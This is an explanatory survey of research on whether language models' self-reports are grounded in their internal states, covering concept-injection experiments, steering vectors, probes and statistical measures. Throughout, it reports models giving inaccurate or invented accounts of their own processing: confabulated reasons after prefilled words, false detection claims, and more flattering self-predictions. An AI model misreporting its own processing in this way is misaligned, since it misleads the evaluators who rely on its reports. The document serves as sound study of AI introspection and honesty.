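# Telling grounded from invented claims within a language model's self-report

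## What it means for a self-report to be partly grounded

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Chatbots built on these models answer questions about themselves as readily as questions about history or code. They will say whether they are sure of an answer, why they gave it, and what is going on inside them. Any text in which a model describes its own states, processes or reasons is a *self-report*. Developers and outside evaluators would like to use self-reports as evidence, because a model that reliably described its own computation would give them an easy way to see errors and motives that its behaviour may not reveal. But a model can also produce the same sentences merely because they are plausible text.

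A single answer can contain both kinds of statement. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a researcher adds a pattern of numbers standing for the ocean to a model's internal computation and then asks the model what is happening in its processing. It answers:

> Something about the ocean is active in my processing. I am a transformer-based language model. The thought feels calm and spacious.

The researcher can test the first sentence by removing the ocean pattern, or replacing it with a volcano pattern, and asking again. If the sentence changes to match, it depends on the pattern. The second sentence is true, but the model would write it with or without the ocean pattern because it learned to do so from its training text. The third sentence has no known test, because nobody can say which measurement inside the network would count as calm or spacious.

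A *claim* is the smallest statement in a self-report that a reader can judge on its own. A claim is *accurate* if it matches the internal state it describes, whatever caused the model to make it. It is *grounded* if it causally depends on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different claim. A claim that does not depend on the state in this way is *invented*, or confabulated. Psychologists use "confabulated" when people sincerely give false reasons for their own behaviour, which Nisbett and Wilson documented in 1977.

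### Activations, steering vectors and probes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is.

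Because of this loop, an internal state can influence a later sentence by two routes. The activations at one token can feed directly into the computation at later tokens. The state can also change which tokens the network samples, and the network then processes those tokens as input, like any other text. Anyone with the transcript can follow the second route as well as the model can.

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector v for "all caps" by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. To steer the model, the experimenter adds αv to the residual stream at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. *Concept injection* means steering the model this way and then asking it what it notices.

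A *probe* reads activations without changing them. The researcher collects activations from labeled examples and fits a simple classifier to predict the labels, often a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) used classifiers to check models' answers to about 50 questions on consciousness. The models, which had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers for underlying belief gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. This kind of result is limited because a probe can find information in the activations that the report never uses. Also, even a perfect probe for belief would show only that the denial matched the model's belief, not that the belief was right, so "I am not sentient" remains as hard to test as "calm and spacious".

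### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions.

Claims within a self-report can differ most plainly in accuracy. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under revision claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing.

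*Grounding* requires that the description depend causally on the thing it describes. Lindsey's example of a claim that fails this requirement is a model's statement that it is a transformer-based language model, which it can learn to write without inspecting its own architecture.

*Internality* requires the influence to run inside the network and not through text the model has already produced. For example, a model may infer from its own odd replies earlier in a conversation that a user has jailbroken it (talked it out of its safety training). The inference can be correct, and it depends on the model's condition, but anyone reading the conversation could have made it.

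The fourth condition, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to pin down. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the push then supplies "love". The sentence is true, it depends on the stimulation, and the influence is internal. But the network did not represent the fact that it was thinking about love at any point before the last word. Lindsey requires such a representation before or during the report, and he acknowledges that his experiments do not show one directly. He instead asks the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. A push towards "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests some intermediate step.

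That step may still be very simple. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule would detect interventions reliably without monitoring the state as such. No accuracy score can distinguish it from real self-monitoring. That requires experiments in which the two would give different answers, and eventually evidence about how the network is organised.

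Lindsey's definition also allows for degrees, since a model may be aware of some components of its state and not others. In his own transcripts, for example, he treats the model's detection and correct naming of an injected concept as verified, but treats its remark that the concept felt "overly intense" as possible embellishment.

### Why a true claim can still be invented

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) keeps only the first two criteria, calls them faithfulness and grounding, and uses the word "introspection" only for reports that have both. A report can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four cases.

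| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Something about the ocean is active", written when the ocean vector is present and not otherwise | "Something about the desert is active", written when the ocean vector is present and not otherwise |
| **Invented** | "I am a transformer-based language model" | "I read the poem aloud several times" |

Invented claims are most likely to mislead an evaluator when they are accurate, because checking them against the facts will not expose them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, give a human parallel. Someone who has read a popular psychology book may correctly guess that they are using the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They guess this because people in general use it, and they would have guessed the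 same when they were not using it. Likewise, a model that always describes its temperature as low will be right nine times in ten if its operators set it low nine times in ten, but its accuracy will fall if they start setting it low less often. Morris and Plunkett care about grounding for safety because a claim that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate in situations unlike those in training.

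Some claims may be grounded but inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to make choices for fictitious characters with randomly generated preferences, then asked the models how much weight each character put on attributes such as price or noise. In two of the smaller models, the stated weights correlated negatively with the weights implied by the choices. This does not prove that the stated weights depended on whatever produced the choices. But a report that is reliably backwards may carry information, and a score for accuracy alone would discard it along with invented claims.

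To test whether a claim is grounded, an experimenter has to change the state it describes and see whether the claim changes too. This test can give a false positive. For example, fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices might make it risk-seeking and separately teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking. The claim would then change whenever the state did, without depending on it. Morris and Plunkett call this *causal bypassing*, and the only general remedy they know of is an intervention that could plausibly produce the right claim only through the state.

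### The overgeneration hypothesis

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing what they think and feel. The *overgeneration hypothesis* holds that this training lets a model describe itself fluently whether or not it has any access to the state it describes. If so, a fluent, detailed report is about as likely without access as with it, and its fluency and detail are almost no evidence of access.

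The hypothesis allows for some introspective access, and people who disagree about whether such access exists still accept much of the hypothesis. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems*, called model outputs "currently spurious as self-reports" because they reflect imitation of human text, incentives from human feedback and explicit instructions. Lindsey, who finds some claims grounded, writes that training text gives models a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) takes reports of experience more seriously than most, but concedes that models might be drawing on literature, dialogue and introspective writing.

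The way developers train models makes the hypothesis likely before any experiment. In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Derek Shiller points out that a model first learns to predict text that others wrote, which requires a good model of people more than a good model of itself. Training on human feedback then rewards answers that users like. In a third phase, the model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as code and proofs. Some self-monitoring might help here, but rereading its own working may help just as much. A reader replying to Shiller suggested that if a network's processes were close enough to human ones, real introspection might be the shortest way to imitate an introspecting human. Shiller considers that speculative. Cappelen and Dever (2024) are far more optimistic. In *Introspective Machines*, they argue that language models may even be better at introspection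 than people, and they defend this view against objections such as the lack of direct routes to self-knowledge in training data.

The wording of a self-report cannot by itself show whether the report is grounded. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, an essay sympathetic to the idea that some self-reports have a functional basis, gives the example of a model fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests with "I don't feel comfortable with this" instead of "I can't help with this". This change gives no reason to think that the model feels anything.

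Evidence for overgeneration would be self-descriptions that fit the model no better than they fit any other model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) looked for this across twelve model entries and nine behavioural evaluations. It compared each model's predictions about itself, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback, with its measured behaviour. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The answers *other* models gave about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The only robust effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. These results fit overgeneration well, but the study tested forecasts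 of behaviour rather than descriptions of a present state, and a model could have some access to what it is computing now and still forecast badly.

Accurate claims whose content no human text could have supplied would count against the hypothesis, or at least against a version in which overgeneration explains everything. Atkinson and colleagues designed their experiment to test for such claims by using random preferences. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest of their models already reported their preferences better than chance. The researchers suspect this is because common sense, such as the knowledge that a washing machine should be quiet, shapes both the choices and the reports. Common sense cannot reveal a random preference, yet a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on the choices learned to report its new preferences well, though only late in training. At an early checkpoint,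 its choices correlated 0.82 with the target preferences, while its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

Those correlations measure accuracy, so the researchers looked separately for grounding. They scored how much each component of the trained add-on weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two profiles in 32 matched pairs of models. The profiles had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate reports. The overlap suggests that the accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The result covers only fine-tuned models in a narrow task, but it shows that a self-report need not be fluent imitation. Words that track activations would be similar evidence. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports such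 tracking for models prompted to examine themselves, but not for the same words in other contexts.

The most direct test would remove the human examples from the training data. In the discussion under *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, one researcher describes training models of about 3 billion parameters on text filtered this way, and says it was hard to build filters that catch everything. If self-description survived thorough filtering, that would be strong evidence that overgeneration was not its source. If it vanished, that would be weaker evidence for overgeneration, because the model might have lost only the vocabulary.

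### The dispute over what counts as introspection

Whether a grounded claim also counts as introspection is a separate question, and much of the debate about it concerns the temperature setting. Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism through a causal process that links the two. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At a high setting, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because, although the model could not read the setting, the setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. Their definition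 resembles philosophical accounts on which people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's, though they take no position on whether those accounts are correct.

The temperature report fails Lindsey's internality criterion, and Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues require *privileged access*, which is information about a state that an outsider could not get from the model's inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the everyday example of a person who knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Song and colleagues therefore count a model as introspecting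 only if its process is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

They also reran the temperature experiment on four GPT-4 and Gemini models. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one, even when the real setting was the opposite. A model also judged its own temperature no better than another model did. The example therefore shows what a causal chain from state to report could look like, but in these models the chain was too weak to make the reports reliable.

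In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova raises three objections to the lightweight account, each meant to suffice alone. The first is that a language model has no persisting subject, only a conversation log that the system rereads at every turn. The second is that its reports rest on public text, so it can sensibly ask "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?", whereas a person who feels hungry cannot wonder whose hunger it is. The third is that if monitoring one's own states is enough for introspection, then a smart heating system that tracks its rooms and reports to its owner's phone also introspects.

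These objections matter to different degrees when scoring claims. The sentence about the ocean can depend on the ocean vector whether or not the "I" in the report refers to anyone. The point about public text is strong against temperature reports but weaker against claims that depend directly on activations. The heating system is the most instructive of the three objections because its readings are grounded. Many simple devices have grounded readings, and people rely on thermometers without supposing that they introspect. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a language model classifying the sentiment of a text reads out its own internal states, yet nobody takes this for introspection on its sentiment representations. They want evidence of states that represent other states, and they grant that the researchers they criticise mostly claim something weaker. The weaker claim is enough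 for an evaluator deciding which parts of a report to believe. Privileged access matters only when the evaluator is asking whether the model adds anything to its transcript.

### Hit rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

Experiments on grounding usually compare intervention trials with *sham trials*, which use the same questions but no intervention. Suppose a researcher runs four of each and records the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether it notices an injected thought.

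| Trials | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Injection | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Sham | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 |

Any value above 0.5 counts as a "yes". The *hit rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of injection trials with a "yes", here two of four, or 50%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sham trials with a "yes", here one of four, or 25%. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always answers "yes" has a hit rate of 100%. Both also depend on the cutoff. Lowering it to 0.35 raises the hit rate to 75% and leaves the false-positive rate at 25%. Raising it to 0.65 leaves the hit rate at 50% and lowers the false-positive rate to zero.

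*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of cutoff. The curve plots hit rate against false-positive rate as the cutoff moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen injection trial scores higher than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting half. The example has 16 injection-sham pairs, and the injection trial scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the answers are informative but reversed.

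All three measures need trials with known labels, so none of them exists for "calm and spacious". They also need enough trials. The production models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gave no false positives in 100 sham trials, but their true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%.

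## Planting a known state and reading the report claim by claim

In concept injection, the researcher chooses which state to plant, so the trials have the labels needed to calculate hit rates and false-positive rates. The method also lets researchers separate three kinds of claim within a single report. *Detection* is the claim that something unusual is present in the model's processing. *Identification* is the claim about what it is. *Elaboration* is any other claim about the state, such as its intensity, feel or origin. Injection experiments support the detection claims of some models but have barely tested elaboration. Researchers still dispute how to interpret a correct identification.

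### How an injection trial works

Lindsey began with 50 randomly selected words, among them "dust", "bread", "secrecy" and "amphitheaters". He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by one of the words, and recorded its activations at a chosen layer on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words and averaged the results. The concept vector is the difference,

v = a − m,

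where a is the activation for the chosen word and m is the average over the other words. The subtraction removes what all such prompts share, such as the fact that a user has asked for information, and leaves mostly what is particular to the word. Lindsey concedes that a vector may still carry meanings he did not intend.

The model then receives a short script in which the user claims to be a researcher who can access the model's internals and inject "thoughts" into its mind, and says this will happen on half of the trials. The script supplies the model's reply, "Ok." The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, the experimenter adds αv to the residual stream at every token from just before "Trial 1" through the end of the model's answer. Lindsey tried strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the model, with 50 trials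 for each combination of strength and layer.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept or a close relative. The claim had to come before the name or together with it, a rule that enforces internality. In one trial with "amphitheaters" planted in a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then used the word "amphitheaters" while describing its mental state, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. Both of its final claims were true, but the trial failed because the model could have reached them by reading its own words.

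The grading is also looser because it accepts an answer that names the concept without separately claiming to detect anything. In one of its examples of acceptable answers, the model says it finds itself drawn to the idea of the planted word. A plain urge to say the word could produce that sentence.

### What Claude Opus 4.1 reported

At the best settings, with a strength of 2 and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with no false positives in 100 sham trials. With 50 trials per setting, the 95% interval around 20% runs from roughly 11% to 33%, and choosing the best setting after trying many tends to inflate the figure. Lindsey considered that the vector might make the model inclined to talk about the concept, and that claiming detection might be the easiest way to do so. In a variant of the prompt, he therefore told the model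 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected the planted concept on 18% of 50 trials, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The model failed in several ways. At low strengths it usually denied noticing anything. Sometimes the denial contained the concept, as when Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The claim that it detected nothing is false, but the vector affected the answer's wording. At high strengths the concept dominated the response, as when a model with "vegetables" planted wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

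Success also varied with the kind of vector. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random vectors, which stand for no known concept, had no effect until Lindsey scaled them to the length of a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model detected only 9 of 100. The 20% success rate for concept vectors also required the model to name the concept correctly, so the gap in detection is wider than these figures suggest. At strength 4, negated concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones. With both random and negated vectors, the model still named things, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", in no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model confabulated these names, though the detection may have been genuine.

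The results depend heavily on the explanation at the start of the script. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers referred to the concept. The results also depend on training. Models trained only to predict text had a success rate no higher than their false-positive rate, and some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals claimed to detect thoughts on many sham trials.

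Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later work on newer models has tested whether they can name a planted concept more than whether they can detect one. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) mainly studied Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters told the model that someone might have planted a thought, then wrote the start of its answer for it, including the claim that it had detected one. With nothing planted, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they planted a concept only while the model read the user's message, it named that concept in most trials. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the experiment without mentioning that the experimenters wrote the start of the answer, so readers could easily mistake the result for evidence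 of detection.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also used a supplied "yes", with two models of the Mamba family, which carry information forward in a running state. The planted word was the top prediction for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. Without the injection, "lightning" ranked below 18,000th in both. The paper notes that this does not establish spontaneous detection. The figures can't be compared with Opus 4.1's 20%, because the newer models never had to decide whether a word had been planted.

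### The "all caps" report, claim by claim

Lindsey's leading example uses an "all caps" vector built from a pair of prompts. Without the vector, Opus 4.1 reported detecting no injected thought. With it, the model reported noticing what appeared to be one, connected it with loudness or shouting, and described it as "overly intense" and standing out unnaturally. Lindsey generated both answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, so the vector accounts for the entire difference.

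Every part of the second answer therefore depends on the vector, including "overly intense", so comparing an injection trial with a sham trial cannot separate the grounded claims from the invented ones. Once a model has written "yes", it may add "overly intense" only because human descriptions of intrusive thoughts often call them intense, regardless of how strong the vector was. A grounded claim has to depend on the particular thing it describes, so each claim needs its own comparison.

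| Claim | Kind | Comparison that would test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected thought is present | Detection | Vector against no vector | Supported: about 20% success against 0 false positives in 100 |
| It relates to loudness or shouting | Identification | One concept's vector against another's | Supported on successful trials, where the name matches the vector |
| It is "overly intense" | Elaboration | Weak vector against strong vector | Untested |
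| It stands out unnaturally | Elaboration | Concept that suits the conversation against one that does not | Untested |

The rates in the first row come from the 50-word experiment because Lindsey chose the "all caps" example for its clarity. He varied the strength of his vectors, so his transcripts might already contain what is needed to test "overly intense", but his grader scored only coherence, detection, naming and their order. For some elaborations, it is hard to think of any comparison that would test them. For example, the model claimed emotional responses when given vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", and Lindsey writes that his experiment was not designed to substantiate those claims.

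Even the evidence supporting detection applies only to that type of claim from the particular model tested. Suppose that half of all trials are injections, and that Opus 4.1 detects 20% of them and has a false-positive rate as high as 3%. A "yes" would still be right about 87% of the time, since 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 0.87. The same "yes" from a variant that often raises false alarms would be much weaker evidence. There is also a dispute about what a "yes" reflects, even in a model without false alarms. It might come from a bias towards agreeing or, as Singh and colleagues argue, from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

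### A planted intention and an invented reason

The elaborations in the "all caps" report may or may not be true, but another of Lindsey's experiments produced elaborations that he knew to be false. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then *prefilled* the answer, writing a random word such as "bread" in the model's place. On the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically, and correctly, called it an accident.

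Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added to the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now tended to accept "bread" as its own. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, he measured how often the model disowned the answer. The matching vector lowered this rate more than the vector for a random other word. Adding the matching vector only after the prefilled word, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The model could still copy out the sentence, so the vector had not simply overwritten what it read.

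The claim "I meant to say that" is therefore grounded in activations that the network computed before the word appeared, and it is accurate about them, since they did represent "bread". But it is wrong about what happened, because Lindsey wrote the word.

Opus 4.1 then explained why the word had come to mind. The real reason was the vector, so the explanation was invented. In one transcript it was plausible and the model stated it confidently, while in the "bread" transcript it was so strange that the model backed away from it. The confident explanation was no better grounded than the strange one, so a reader could not have used its plausibility or the model's confidence to tell that it was false. People make similar mistakes. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people pick one of two photographed faces, then showed them the other one. Many missed the switch, and some explained why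 they had picked a face they had rejected.

The best layer for this experiment was slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the two-thirds layer, which worked best for detection, had little effect. Lindsey concludes that different kinds of self-report probably rely on different mechanisms. Success with one kind is therefore weak evidence for trusting another.

### The content-agnostic hypothesis

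Lindsey's 20% figure counts only trials on which the model both detected the concept and named it, so it cannot show whether the two claims have a common source. His discussion suggests that they may not. He writes that the interesting thing to explain is how the model notices an injection at all. Once it has noticed, it is unsurprising that the model talks about the concept, because steered models tend to talk about whatever they are steered towards.

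*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) developed this idea into a hypothesis and tested it. On this account, an internal signal registers that something is off but not what it is. The model answers "yes" and then has to name the concept. The steering pushes it towards the planted concept, while its habits push it towards a stock answer, and the name depends on which push is stronger. If this is right, wrong names should reflect the model's default words and be unrelated to the planted concept.

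One study ran Lindsey's protocol on two large open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts and almost 88,000 injection trials. Neither model gave a false positive, but there were only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models detected an injection much more often than they correctly named the concept.

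| Model | Detection, by layer | Correct name, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

Qwen's detection rate peaked with injection at layer 30, and its naming rate peaked with injection at layer 70. Both of Llama's rates peaked at layer 30, where it gave the right name in about four in ten detections.

The models often gave the same wrong names. Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept on 4,733 trials, and on 3,542 of them (74.8%) it named "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both. Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong names were more concrete and more positive than the planted words. Claude models have given similar answers. A variant of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals most often named "apple" and "elephant" on sham trials, where there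 was nothing to identify, and Sonnet 4.5 defaulted to "elephant".

It is only partly clear why "apple" is the most common wrong answer. When asked to "name a word" without steering, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, which suggests a stock answer. But Llama gave it only 0.01% and still named it more often than any other wrong concept.

Lederman and Mahowald's grading weakens one step of their argument. They reason that a mechanism sensitive to content should produce wrong names related to the planted concept. But their grader was instructed to count anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so "weather" would pass for "lightning". Near misses were therefore mostly marked correct, and the names marked wrong were bound to look unrelated. This makes the absence of related errors weaker evidence for their argument, although the low rate of correct naming and the dominance of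 one word are stronger evidence under such lenient grading.

In the next experiment, the researchers tried to change one claim without changing the other by replacing the model's "Ok." in the script with the concept itself, for example "Bread." On sham trials, this odd reply never led either model to claim an injection. On injection trials, it raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gain in naming was 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its largest gain in detection was 11.4 points. Llama's gains were closer, at 9.3 points in naming and 7.8 in detection, both at the same layer. Some of the increase in naming is automatic, because a model that detects more often has more chances to name. But if both rates are shares of the same trials, the proportion of Llama's detections that came with the right name also rose, from about 28% to 48%. Anyone who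 read "Bread." in the transcript could have made the same guess, so the extra correct names are not evidence of access to activations.

Lederman and Mahowald then stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, so it wrote its answer unsteered. Detection hardly changed. Mentions of the planted concept fell sharply when the injection was at layer 50 or later, which suggests that the steering had been supplying many of the names while the model wrote. When the injection was at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early did not significantly change how often the concept appeared.

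In their last experiment, Lederman and Mahowald measured when names appeared in Qwen's answers, with injections at layers 20 to 35 and steering throughout. "Apple" and other wrong names appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. In many answers the detection claim was clear from the first token. They take this to mean that the model falls back on "apple" unless the steering is strong enough to push it to another word, which takes time. Since stopping the steering early made no significant difference at these layers, most of that push must come from changes the injection had already made to the prompt's activations.

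*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studied the circuits involved, also found evidence that detection and identification can be separated, though they may overlap.

If the hypothesis is right, a correct name is still grounded, because a different vector would have led to a different name. But it would fail Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, because the model would have no internal recognition that this concept is the unusual thing it detected. "Apple" is invented, since Qwen gives that answer for hundreds of different concepts. Either kind of name can follow the same "yes", and the "yes" can be equally well grounded in both cases.

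### Choosing the concept after steering has stopped

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the steering before the model answered. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller open-weight model with 64 layers. As a transformer reads, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token at each layer, and later tokens draw on this store, the *KV cache*. They steered the model at layers 21 to 42 while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the steering vector and asked their question, so any information the model still had about the injection had to come from the cache.

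They measured detection as the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". When the prompt simply described the experiment, planting a concept raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document arguing that transformers can introspect, planting a concept raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

To test identification, they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, plus the option of no injection, and asked for a number. They shuffled the list five times for each trial. They read the answer with the *logit lens*, which converts an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities as if they had come from the last layer. At layer 62, under the best of 24 prompts, the probability of the planted concept was 99.9% for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth. Cats and bread were never identified.

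The researchers summarised these results as mutual information, which measures how much the answer reveals about the planted concept:

MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

where i is the planted concept, j is the answer and the sum runs over all pairs. Useless answers would give 0 bits and perfect answers would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits, which is about as informative as narrowing nine options down to three. With the plain description the figure was 0.61 bits, and with the document on introspection it was 1.05.

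This finding rules out the simplest explanation of correct names, that the model names a concept only because the steering is still pushing it to say the word. The steering had stopped by the time the model answered, and the answer was a digit whose meaning changed with each shuffle, so a push toward the word "truth" would not produce the right digit. Random noise of the same strength barely changed the answers to the detection question, so the effect was not a reaction to just any disturbance.

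The finding does not refute the content-agnostic hypothesis, which concerns the mechanism behind the "yes". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment shows that the effects of steering persist, but not whether the mechanism that detects the injection can use them. The cache still contains activations with the concept mixed in. A list that includes "truth" might bring out that trace much as it would if the model had just read a passage about truth, without the model recognizing that anyone had planted it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They say they have evidence that the model can report which concept was involved in an intervention, but do not claim that it monitors its own states.

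Their other results are mixed on whether detection and identification share a source. Across the 24 prompts, Qwen-32B tended to identify the concept better under prompts that made it more sensitive to injections, with a correlation of 0.68. That is some evidence for a common capacity in this model. In two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, neither significant. Even Qwen-32B identified concepts best under a prompt where its detection was at chance.

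The logit lens also decodes the model's intermediate activations rather than its self-report. Information about the concept dropped sharply in the last two layers, so a claim the model actually wrote could be much less informative than its activations at layer 62.

The same data show why a high success rate for a concept does not mean we can trust the model when it names that concept. The table below is for the prompt with the document on introspection, and its third column averages over all nine planted concepts. The researchers planted each concept equally often, so if we treat the probabilities as guesses, dividing the second column by nine times the third gives the chance that a named concept is the right one.

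| Concept | Named when planted | Named on average | Right when named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |

The readout almost never misses programming when it is present, but it also gives "programming" for many other concepts, so that answer is wrong about three-quarters of the time. "Apple" is an extreme case of the same problem. The readout misses love more often than not, but when it gives "love", it is usually right. To judge how far to trust an answer, an evaluator needs to know how often the model gives it when a different concept, or none, is present.

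## Whether detection itself is grounded

Claims of detection need the same check as names. Sham trials cannot show how an injection affects a model's answers in general. Suppose adding any vector makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. The model would then claim to detect an injected thought only when there was an injection, as it would if the claim were grounded, even if it had detected nothing. To rule out this kind of causal bypassing, researchers have to ask the model other questions under the same injection.

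### A general bias towards "yes"

The simplest control is to steer the model while asking plain questions whose answer is no. Lindsey did this with Claude models and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B 20 such questions, steering each model with the ten concepts it had detected most often. Among the questions a model answered "no" without steering, only one per model had a "yes" rate above 3% with steering. These were "Do snakes have eyelids?" for Llama, at 11.2%, and "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" for Qwen, at 22.7%, which fits Qwen's tendency to name "apple".

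This control may be too easy to pass. A model gives "no" a very high probability when asked whether humans can breathe underwater, so a modest bias towards "yes" will not change its answer. The question about injected thoughts is stranger, and the model reads in the script that "yes" will be right half of the time. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the script but changed what it asked about. In one version, the user claimed to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands. With steering at layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen answered that it could feel hands on 29% of trials. In another, the user asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen never answered "yes" without steering, but with the same steering, 16.3% of its coherent answers were "yes".

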